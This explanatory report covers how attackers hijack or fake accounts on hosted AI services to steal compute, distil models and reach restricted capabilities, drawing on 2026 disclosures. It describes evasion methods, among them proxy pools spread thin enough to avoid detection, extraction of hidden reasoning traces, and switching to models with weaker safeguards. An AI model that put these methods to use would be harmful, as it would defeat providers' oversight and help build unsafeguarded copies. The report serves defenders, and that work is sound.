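# Defending AI services against account takeover and high-volume capability extraction

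## How AI services are accessed and what attackers want from them

The developers of the most capable AI models usually keep them private and sell access. These hosted models run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. Customers use an account to send the model text, receive text back and pay, and the provider can limit, investigate or close that account. Providers control who may use the model and for what through these accounts, so attackers target the accounts. Some attackers take over real customers' accounts, and others open thousands of fake ones. They use these accounts to run the model at someone else's expense, train a rival model on its answers, or get help with work that the provider blocks.

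Capability extraction now happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had reported more than 151 million exchanges in a single campaign. Between the two reports, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Nearly all the public evidence comes from the US government and the companies that own the models, and outsiders cannot inspect the traffic behind it.

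### Ways to reach a hosted model

The most familiar route is a chat subscription, where a person signs in to a website or app and pays a flat monthly fee. The provider can see the prompts and answers, the payment card, the time of every message, the network address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the characteristics of the browser or phone. The browser and phone characteristics reveal enough that attackers try to fake them. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and state-backed operators, has seen several tools in use, including browsers that disguise a machine's "fingerprint".

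Software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands one program uses to call another. It identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that tells the provider which account to charge. The provider still sees payment details and the content and timing of requests, but the network address usually belongs to a server and there is no browser to examine. The provider can also use request metadata, the technical details that accompany each call. Anthropic used this metadata to trace one set of accounts to individual researchers at a Chinese laboratory.

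Many businesses buy access from a cloud company instead, and what the model's developer can see then depends on the contract. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways of buying Claude through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. With Claude Platform, Anthropic runs the model, processes the content and sets the limits on use, while Amazon handles login and billing. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon does all of this itself. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic receives neither the prompts nor the answers that pass through Bedrock, so the developer, which stands to lose most from copying, sees the least of this traffic. Amazon keeps traffic to the newest Claude models, the Fable 5 series, for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, but keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. For most of OpenAI's models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier has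 flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Content can also be missing on the direct route, because some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Hospitals and law firms may want these contracts to protect confidential information. However, a platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 used a zero data retention service to hide what its users were asking.

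A routing service, or aggregator, gives its customers one key for models from many companies and forwards each request to the model they choose. Developers use these services for convenience. The model provider sees the text and time of each request, but the payment and network address are the router's, so many users can look like one large customer. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that aggregators automatically obscure user metadata and that Chinese laboratories take advantage of this.

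A proxy service also forwards requests, but through its own pool of accounts and often for people the provider would turn away. In China, these services are called "transfer stations." Unlike a router, a proxy service makes one operator look to the provider like thousands of unrelated customers. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with capability-extraction traffic mixed in among ordinary requests.

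### Tokens and the bill

Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. In December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding jobs, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, made up of 20 cents for input, 30 cents for output and 8 cents for running time. Customers who can wait for answers can submit requests in batches at half the token price.

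Because billing is metered, anyone who holds the key can spend the owner's money, and some owners find out only from the invoice. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report for the login-security company Okta, describes a software architect whose April bill came to $25,000 for use he had not authorised. At the prices above, that would pay for about 43,000 of those coding sessions. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

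Subscriptions have a different weakness. They charge a flat fee for use up to the provider's limit, so a heavy user can get far more than the same money would buy through the API. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers to save money.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" and the teacher outputs "16:25". The pair goes into the student's training data. Before training, the student might give that answer a probability of 5 per cent. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.0 here, and slightly adjusts the student's internal numbers to reduce it. When the probability reaches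 60 per cent, the penalty is about 0.5.

A student trained on only this pair would memorise one arrival time. When it trains on thousands of pairs with different times, it can lower the total penalty more by learning to add minutes to a clock time than by memorising answers. The same procedure works for harder skills, such as finding a fault in a large program, but it takes more and longer examples.

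Distillation is a standard and often legitimate method. AI companies distil their own large models into small, cheap ones that can run on a phone. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, explains that a company doing this can also use the teacher's inner workings, including the probability it gave to every alternative answer. An outsider gets only the finished text, and so learns less from each exchange. Distillation becomes unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms, and providers then call it "illicit", "adversarial" or an attack. The Forum also objects on safety grounds, because the student can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

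Attackers particularly want the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. If the question is when a train arrives that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, the trace might read "ten minutes take us to 15:00, that leaves 85, and 85 minutes after 15:00 is 16:25." A student model trained on the trace is shown this method and corrected at every step, while one trained only on the answer has to find a method itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers collecting triplets of prompt, answer and trace for this purpose. Providers generally hide the full trace, and Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

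Anthropic also reports, from its own research, that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that barely touch on those subjects, because reasoning carries over across fields. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, a filter that blocks only dangerous topics will not stop attackers from acquiring dangerous abilities.

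Anthropic found that attackers in one campaign also used Claude, the teacher model, to grade answers against a marking scheme. The grades supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and learns from the marks it gets. A detector that looks only for prompts asking for worked solutions would miss such traffic.

### Three aims and three sources of accounts

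The most obvious aim is to use computing power that someone else pays for. The security industry calls running models on stolen credentials LLMjacking, after "large language model". Many attackers resell the access. Kirk found offers at 70 to 90 per cent below standard subscription prices, while Techzine, a technology news site, reported discounts of 40 to 60 per cent in an earlier campaign. Demand seems to be rising. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled during the year.

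The distillation campaigns aim to copy general capability, and the suspects are companies that build their own models. Other people want a restricted capability, which the provider blocks by default or offers only to vetted users. The main examples are advanced work on dangerous viruses and on breaking into computer systems. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform's developer later set it up to use more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

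Attackers get accounts by seizing them from real customers, opening fraudulent ones with false details or stolen payment data, or renting the use of them from proxy services. The table gives a documented case for each combination of account source and attacker aim.

| Source of the account | Compute that others pay for | Copying general capability | Reaching restricted capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
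| Seized | Kirk: a hijacked account with a bill of $25,000 | Mitchell: compromised credentials in campaigns against Google's models | Anthropic: a stolen API key used for about three weeks to attack other organisations |
| Fraudulent | Kirk: a reseller hoarding $100 sign-up credits from AWS | Anthropic: a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts serving one company | Anthropic: a disguised account used to plan bird flu experiments, on weaker models only |
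| Rented | Kirk: nearly 900 active users of the same reseller | Anthropic: laboratories buying access from proxy networks | Anthropic: a customer of a reseller drafting a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox |

All nine combinations occur, but the categories overlap. The stolen key in the top row served two aims, since the victim paid for the usage while the attacker got help with intrusions. Rented accounts overlap with the other two kinds because a proxy service has to take over accounts or open them fraudulently before it can rent them out. The distinction still matters to a defender because closing a rented account removes only one of the proxy service's thousands of accounts, and the customer's next request goes through another.

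Some cases fit none of the cells. Many customers of proxy services want help with ordinary work but live where the provider does not sell access. A company that wants to copy a model may not need an account, because some proxy services record their users' conversations and sell them. Anthropic found one Chinese company training on transcripts it had bought this way.

### Why volume matters

The three aims require different amounts of traffic. Stealing computing power does damage in proportion to use, so a spending cap directly limits the loss. Getting restricted work done may take very little traffic; the customer who drafted the orthopoxvirus application took about an hour. Copying takes a great deal of traffic. A rival learns almost nothing from one answer about a train, which costs a fraction of a cent to produce, but can train a model on a large, well-chosen collection of answers.

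A collection does not have to be enormous to have some effect. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated several campaigns, trained a small student model on 3,000 queries from each, and tested it on school mathematics problems. The improvement depended heavily on the choice of questions. Campaigns disguised well enough to escape every detector in the study produced at most 42 per cent of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. The study tested only a small model learning a single skill, whereas the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to particular companies range from about 150,000 exchanges to the 151 million mentioned above.

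Even volumes like these are cheap compared with developing a leading model, so price alone will not stop attackers from copying one. At the Opus 5.5 prices, a 250-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 2.1 cents. A million such exchanges cost $21,000, or half that in batches, and 151 million would cost about $3.2 million. Real campaigns often involve long coding tasks that use far more tokens, but an attacker with stolen keys or free credits may pay very little of the bill.

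The attacker needs many accounts, because a million requests from one customer would stand out. Khilar spread about 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts. That is about 33 per account, no more than a typical user of the chat service in the study sent. The prompts can also look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions with complete reasoning, which any consultant might send. Variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest an attack, but a provider can see that pattern only by looking at the accounts together.

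A defender therefore starts by learning what attack campaigns look like, then protects genuine accounts, vets new ones and limits how much each account can use the service. The defender must detect any remaining attacks from a single account's traffic or from links between accounts. The provider can also make each answer less useful for copying the model's capabilities, and it must decide how to respond to suspected campaigns without driving away customers.

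## Recognising a campaign: the cases documented in 2026

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government published accusations about extraction campaigns during 2026. Together they name eight Chinese companies, whose alleged conduct varies considerably. According to Anthropic, Alibaba sent millions of requests a day through a few thousand accounts, with the same instruction inserted in each request; Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude; and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations. A detector built for Alibaba's traffic would probably miss the other two.

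### The disclosures

In one of the smaller cases, Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to get access to those models.

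On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

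In an April memo, the White House alleged the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to build its newly released Kimi K3 model and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

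The most formal accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies dated the campaigns back to late 2024, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They listed the American models that several of the companies had targeted, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but gave no count of accounts or exchanges for any company. Anthropic's September report gives many such counts. It covers all of these companies except StepFun, lists Z.AI under its Chinese name, Zhipu, and adds the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime.

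OpenAI described a case of its own on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says the operators sought "protected reasoning", OpenAI's name for the hidden reasoning trace. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, the day OpenAI says it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

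The table lists the campaigns for which a company has published both a volume and a period. Each daily average is the volume divided by the number of days in the period. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the volume covers all 92 days from May to July.

| Suspected operator | Period in 2026 | Exchanges or prompts | Average per day | Accounts reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
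| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in its relay network | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | no figure | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 | Anthropic |
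| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | Johnson, on OpenAI |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts every exchange it attributes to a company, while OpenAI counts only prompts that matched the extraction pattern. Exchanges also vary in length, from a short question to a long stretch of programming. Anthropic found eighty times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as in its whole February disclosure, but it had strengthened its classifiers during the year, so the apparent growth may reflect better detection.

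The table has no row for SenseTime because Anthropic published no volume for it. Anthropic probably could not have measured the volume of purchased transcripts. Third-party applications and routing services had logged ordinary users' conversations and sold them, so the conversations looked like ordinary use in Anthropic's traffic and the sales took place outside it.

### Proxy services as a business

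A proxy service gets access cheaply or for free and resells it below the list price. It can profit from any account that costs less to obtain than the usage it allows is worth. Some of these accounts are stolen or opened under false identities, but many are available because of gaps in the providers' own pricing.

机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, collected complaints from users who said that OpenAI had banned them in a wave of account closures on 8 November. According to these reports, the worst-hit accounts included ones whose owners had sold their free API credits, subscriptions shared by several people, seats on team plans, student accounts and accounts opened in countries where OpenAI charges less, such as Turkey, Egypt and the Philippines. Resellers had also converted flat-rate subscriptions to OpenAI's coding tool into API access. OpenAI had not confirmed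 the wave at the time, and some users denied doing any of these things. The list is still plausible as a description of what resellers trade in, since nearly every item is a way of paying less than the metered price.

The margins can be large. Suppose an operator opens a cloud account under a false name, collects a $100 sign-up credit and resells it at 80 per cent off. The operator takes in $20 and needs only a disposable email address and a little automated work. If the provider closes the account when half the credit is gone, the operator still takes in $10, or $10,000 across a thousand such accounts. A ban therefore hurts the operator only if a replacement account is expensive or slow to get, and at present replacements are often cheap and quick. After Anthropic banned the accounts in its February cases, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

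Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters". They spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that resell Claude, so that no single closure stops the service. The NSA, CISA and the FBI add that Chinese companies switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them.

Some operators also sell their customers' conversations to laboratories, often without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that the service's purpose is to harvest conversations. The absence of MiniMax's own models gives some support to that inference but does not prove it.

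Rival laboratories can end up using the same pool of accounts. Alibaba first reached Claude through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from private homes). When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

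Anthropic does not explain why competitors would share a supplier, but the arrangement probably benefits both the supplier and the laboratories. A pool big enough for one laboratory's busiest day has spare capacity on most other days, which its operator will want to sell. Each laboratory avoids the work of maintaining thousands of false identities, and other customers' traffic helps hide its own. The laboratories do not need to cooperate, and may not even know that they use the same service.

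When laboratories share a pool of accounts, a defender who adds up the accounts behind each laboratory will count some of them twice, and tracing one request to Xiaomi is weak evidence of who sent the next one from the same account. But closing a shared pool interrupts several laboratories at once.

It also interrupts customers who have nothing to do with distillation. One was an app studio in China that used proxy services to run more than 20 dating apps. Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day, more than eight times Xiaomi's daily average. The studio's purpose was fraud, so a provider that treated every heavy user of a proxy pool as a distiller would misclassify it.

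### Relays

In a relay, a company forwards its own users' real requests to another company's model. Moonshot ran one, according to Anthropic. People who asked for an answer from Kimi, Moonshot's model, received one from Claude and had no way of knowing it. Over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests, most of them to Claude Opus. It also kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. A company that runs this kind of relay can sell its customers a better answer and then train on it.

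DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for signs that the user was working through a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged those users and relayed selected requests from them to Opus. Programming sessions are long and show a model planning, using tools and correcting itself, the behaviour a laboratory building a coding model would most like to copy. The relayed sessions would also have been hard to distinguish by their form from those of Anthropic's paying customers, who use the same tools.

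Xiaomi recorded conversations between users and its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did not send Claude's answers back to the users. Xiaomi had offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, then extended the offer. Most of the replayed traffic began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the free trial to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. A company might extend a popular trial for more ordinary reasons, and the published evidence does not rule them out.

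Relaying customers' requests exposes the data in them. The requests Xiaomi relayed to Anthropic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Moonshot's requests included surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, uploaded by someone Anthropic believes had worked with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers had entrusted their material to one company, and a foreign competitor of that company received it.

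A relay is hard for defenders to recognise because the questions it sends are genuine. They come from many people with unrelated problems, so the mix of topics resembles ordinary use, and they aren't repetitive like prompts a laboratory has written for extraction.

### Heavy traffic and thin traffic

Dividing requests by accounts brings out a difference that the totals hide. At its peak the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

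3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day.

That is one every 100 seconds, day and night. For Moonshot's relay the sum is

300,000 ÷ (10 days × 5,380 accounts) ≈ 6 exchanges per account per day.

Someone using Claude to tidy up a few emails might send as many. The figure of 6 is probably too low, because Anthropic does not say that all 5,380 accounts were active during the ten days or that they carried no other traffic. If only one in ten was active, the rate was about 56, which is still a fifteenth of Alibaba's.

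Daily volume per account varied widely across the other campaigns. One Zhipu operation used 273 accounts for 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. If it rotated through the accounts a few at a time, the rate for each account in use was higher. Xiaomi averaged about 13 per account per day. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of 2 per user per day.

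Heavy traffic from a single account can help a defender spot a campaign, but volume alone is weak evidence. A new account that runs around the clock at 860 exchanges a day is unusual for an individual but not for a business with an automated product. The content of the requests can settle whether the account is part of a campaign. Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in a form that Alibaba could save as training data. A provider that knows this prompt can search for it.

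Limits on each account are also effective here. At Moonshot's rate of 6 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 500,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up 3 million exchanges a day. The largest pool in any published case had a little over 20,000 accounts.

A per-account limit loose enough for ordinary customers would not stop an account that sends six requests a day. Khilar's simulated campaign ran at nearly the same rate, about 33 queries per account per week, so it was realistic in at least this respect. To detect such campaigns, the defender has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, network or timing, and judge them as a group. Most of Moonshot's accounts, for example, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

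Accounts that each send few requests can still be linked if those requests are similar. OpenAI's suspects each sent very few matching prompts, but the prompts all tried to do the same unusual thing: get the model to restore encrypted reasoning from another conversation. That similarity allowed OpenAI to count 4,000 users. A relay that only passes on customers' questions would not show such a pattern, and Moonshot's relay became easier to recognise when it went back for the reasoning.

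Some campaigns also begin with a test phase. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. Test traffic is varied, unlike the uniform traffic that follows, so a provider that watches only for repetition will start looking too late. Providers may have little time to respond. In OpenAI's case, the number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled between 25 and 28 July.

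### Zhipu and the cyber capabilities

In most of these cases the laboratory wanted general reasoning and programming ability. Zhipu also sought a capability that American companies restrict, and its case is the clearest published example of an attempt to distil a restricted capability.

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was already using Claude for general-purpose work on training data. In June it used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had captured from Claude. It also had Claude write tasks and solutions, filter training data and judge other models' outputs.

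Then, ahead of the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned to hacking skills. They turned public collections of known software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such exercises suit training because it is easy to check whether the player has retrieved the text. Zhipu lacked a set of expert solutions, and it needed a model that could find them.

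Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable has tighter safeguards on cyber work than Anthropic's other public models, and they spoiled the results enough that Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees switched to the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, and to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the employees chose both models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

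The safeguards on Fable worked, but the campaign continued. A provider that protects only its newest model leaves its older ones available for supporting work, and a filter may be far less likely to flag grading a solution than producing one. No company can prevent this alone if a competitor's model will answer the same requests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting that the safeguards on its best model worked and a rival's did not, though it also admits that Opus 4.6 was used in the campaign.

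The consequences differ from those of an intrusion with a stolen key, where the provider can stop helping the criminal by closing the account. A laboratory that has trained the skill into its own model keeps it and can pass it on to every user of that model. Anthropic does not report how much GLM 5.3 gained from the exercise.

### How the companies made their attributions

A provider can often link accounts to each other well before it can identify who is behind them. Anthropic treated DeepSeek's accounts in February as one operation because they shared payment methods and had identical request patterns and coordinated timing. This evidence points to a common operator, but that operator could be a proxy service with many customers. To attribute the accounts to a laboratory, investigators also need evidence that identifies the customer.

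In the February cases, Anthropic says it identified the actors using network addresses, request metadata, the servers involved and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Timing is much weaker evidence than a match with named employees, since other people may also have reasons to be active around a product launch.

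The September report expresses high confidence in its attributions but does not give the evidence for each company. Some of that evidence probably came from what the suspects typed into Claude. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop internal infrastructure for building models. Such work tends to contain project names and file paths. If this is how Anthropic knows what Zhipu's employees thought of its rivals' safeguards, the evidence may be very good, but it is in logs that nobody outside Anthropic can read.

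OpenAI published less. It attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson notes that the company offered no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to provide any "for security reasons".

Outsiders can still make a few checks, such as whether the accusers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe operators who took protected reasoning from one session and had the model restore it in another, and both connect the technique with Moonshot. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the method is real, but their report doesn't show who used it. The companies' agreement is some evidence for their account, but they exchange information about such incidents and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

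Some details in the agencies' advisory are hard to reconcile with the public record. Among the models from which DeepSeek took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek issued several versions of its models, so only the dates may be wrong. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI lets anyone download it for free. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, trying Fable. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but the advisory as printed is less reliable on particulars than its long lists of model names suggest.

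The accusers also have policy goals. Anthropic has long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from 新智元, another Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI used its November statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, to call on Congress for tighter export controls. It also reports that, by OpenAI's count, routine enforcement bans thousands of coordinated accounts, and in some weeks tens of thousands. OpenAI can ban accounts without knowing which laboratory is behind them, but sanctions and lawsuits depend on knowing, so the thin public evidence matters far more for them.

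### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry responded to the accusation about Kimi K3 in July. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* reports.

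Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory on 9 September. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning asked the United States to stop "smearing China" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, accused Washington of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese firms.

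The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and American officials confuse the issue when they speak as if it were theft in itself. But the accusation is mainly about how the companies got the data. The spokesperson says that China's open models are available to American firms, but those firms don't need a false name or a stolen card to download them. The ministries gave no specific answer about the fake accounts, the relays and the shared subscriptions.

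Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, made the same observation at the time and added that none of the six companies was publicly known to have rebutted the specific allegations by 10 September. OpenAI named Moonshot at the end of that month, and Johnson's article appeared before a request for comment had been answered. Little can be inferred from that silence, because to disprove the charge a company would have to open its training data to inspection, which few AI companies in either country would agree to do.

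## Protecting genuine accounts and API keys from takeover

Proxy services fill their pools partly with accounts and keys stolen from real customers, and other criminals use the same access for break-ins. A password lets a thief log in, if they can also pass any second check the account requires. A session token, which a website stores in the browser to keep the user logged in, lets them skip the login page. An API key lets their software use the model without logging in. A defence that protects one of the three may not protect the other two.

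### How owners lose their credentials

In phishing, an attacker tricks the owner into handing over a credential. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a fake portal that invited people to join a group of AI users and got them to paste in data containing an active access token. With the token, the thieves didn't need the victims' passwords or their second login check.

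Password-stealing malware copies whatever the browser has saved. It often arrives inside another program, such as a doctored copy of a popular video game. Kirk examined a batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and held thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

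Some of this malware poses as an AI product. Anthropic found websites that offered cheap access to leading models and had visitors install a program resembling Claude Code. The program sent the attackers every credential on the machine, and when credentials were reset, it sent the new ones too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "discounted Claude" but gave customers answers from a different model. It also stole their real Anthropic logins and sold them to proxy services.

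Many keys leak by accident. A developer writes a key into a program while testing it, forgets to take it out and publishes the program. Criminals search public code, websites, phone apps and packaged server software for these keys. One operator in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them automatically.

Attackers can also steal a careful company's API key through a supplier. One group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several model providers. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns of malicious software packages that copy credentials from the computers of developers who install them, then infect whatever those developers publish next.

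*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that attackers most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials in the cases handled in 2026 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response team. These credentials are often worth more than an API key because their holder may be able to create new keys and switch on models the owner has never used.

### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes how intruders stole cloud credentials from a server with a known software flaw and tried them on the Claude models in the victim's cloud account. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services. At this stage it only checked what each credential allowed and, where possible, whether the owner was logging prompts, without running any real queries.

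Brucato also worked out the most that one victim could lose. The account's quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

This was a theoretical ceiling, and Brucato did not report a victim who had lost that much.

The first big legal case followed in December 2024, when Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into three groups. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, and users made images, often sexual ones of celebrities. The members got in with customers' credentials collected from public sources, then altered the services to get around the safeguards, so the victims' accounts gave them restricted capabilities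 as well as free computing power.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. Members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. Microsoft called the case a powerful deterrent. The seizure disrupted this network, but other sellers were soon doing the same business more openly.

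Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers, or 972 a day. By January 2026, one set of machines was scanning the internet for AI servers, a second was testing the servers found, usually two to eight hours later, and a marketplace was selling access to models from more than 30 providers. The scanners mainly looked for servers that their owners had left open with no login, so the attackers often didn't need a stolen key.

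Resellers exploit free credits, stolen cards, unprotected customer-support bots and disputed card payments, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard. They mostly run open-source programs that also have legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's requests over several API keys.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described a mature version of this market. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google concludes from the price that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The price alone would not prove this, because there are other sources of cheap access, but Google also traced one of Jet Night's suppliers, who made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight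 hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

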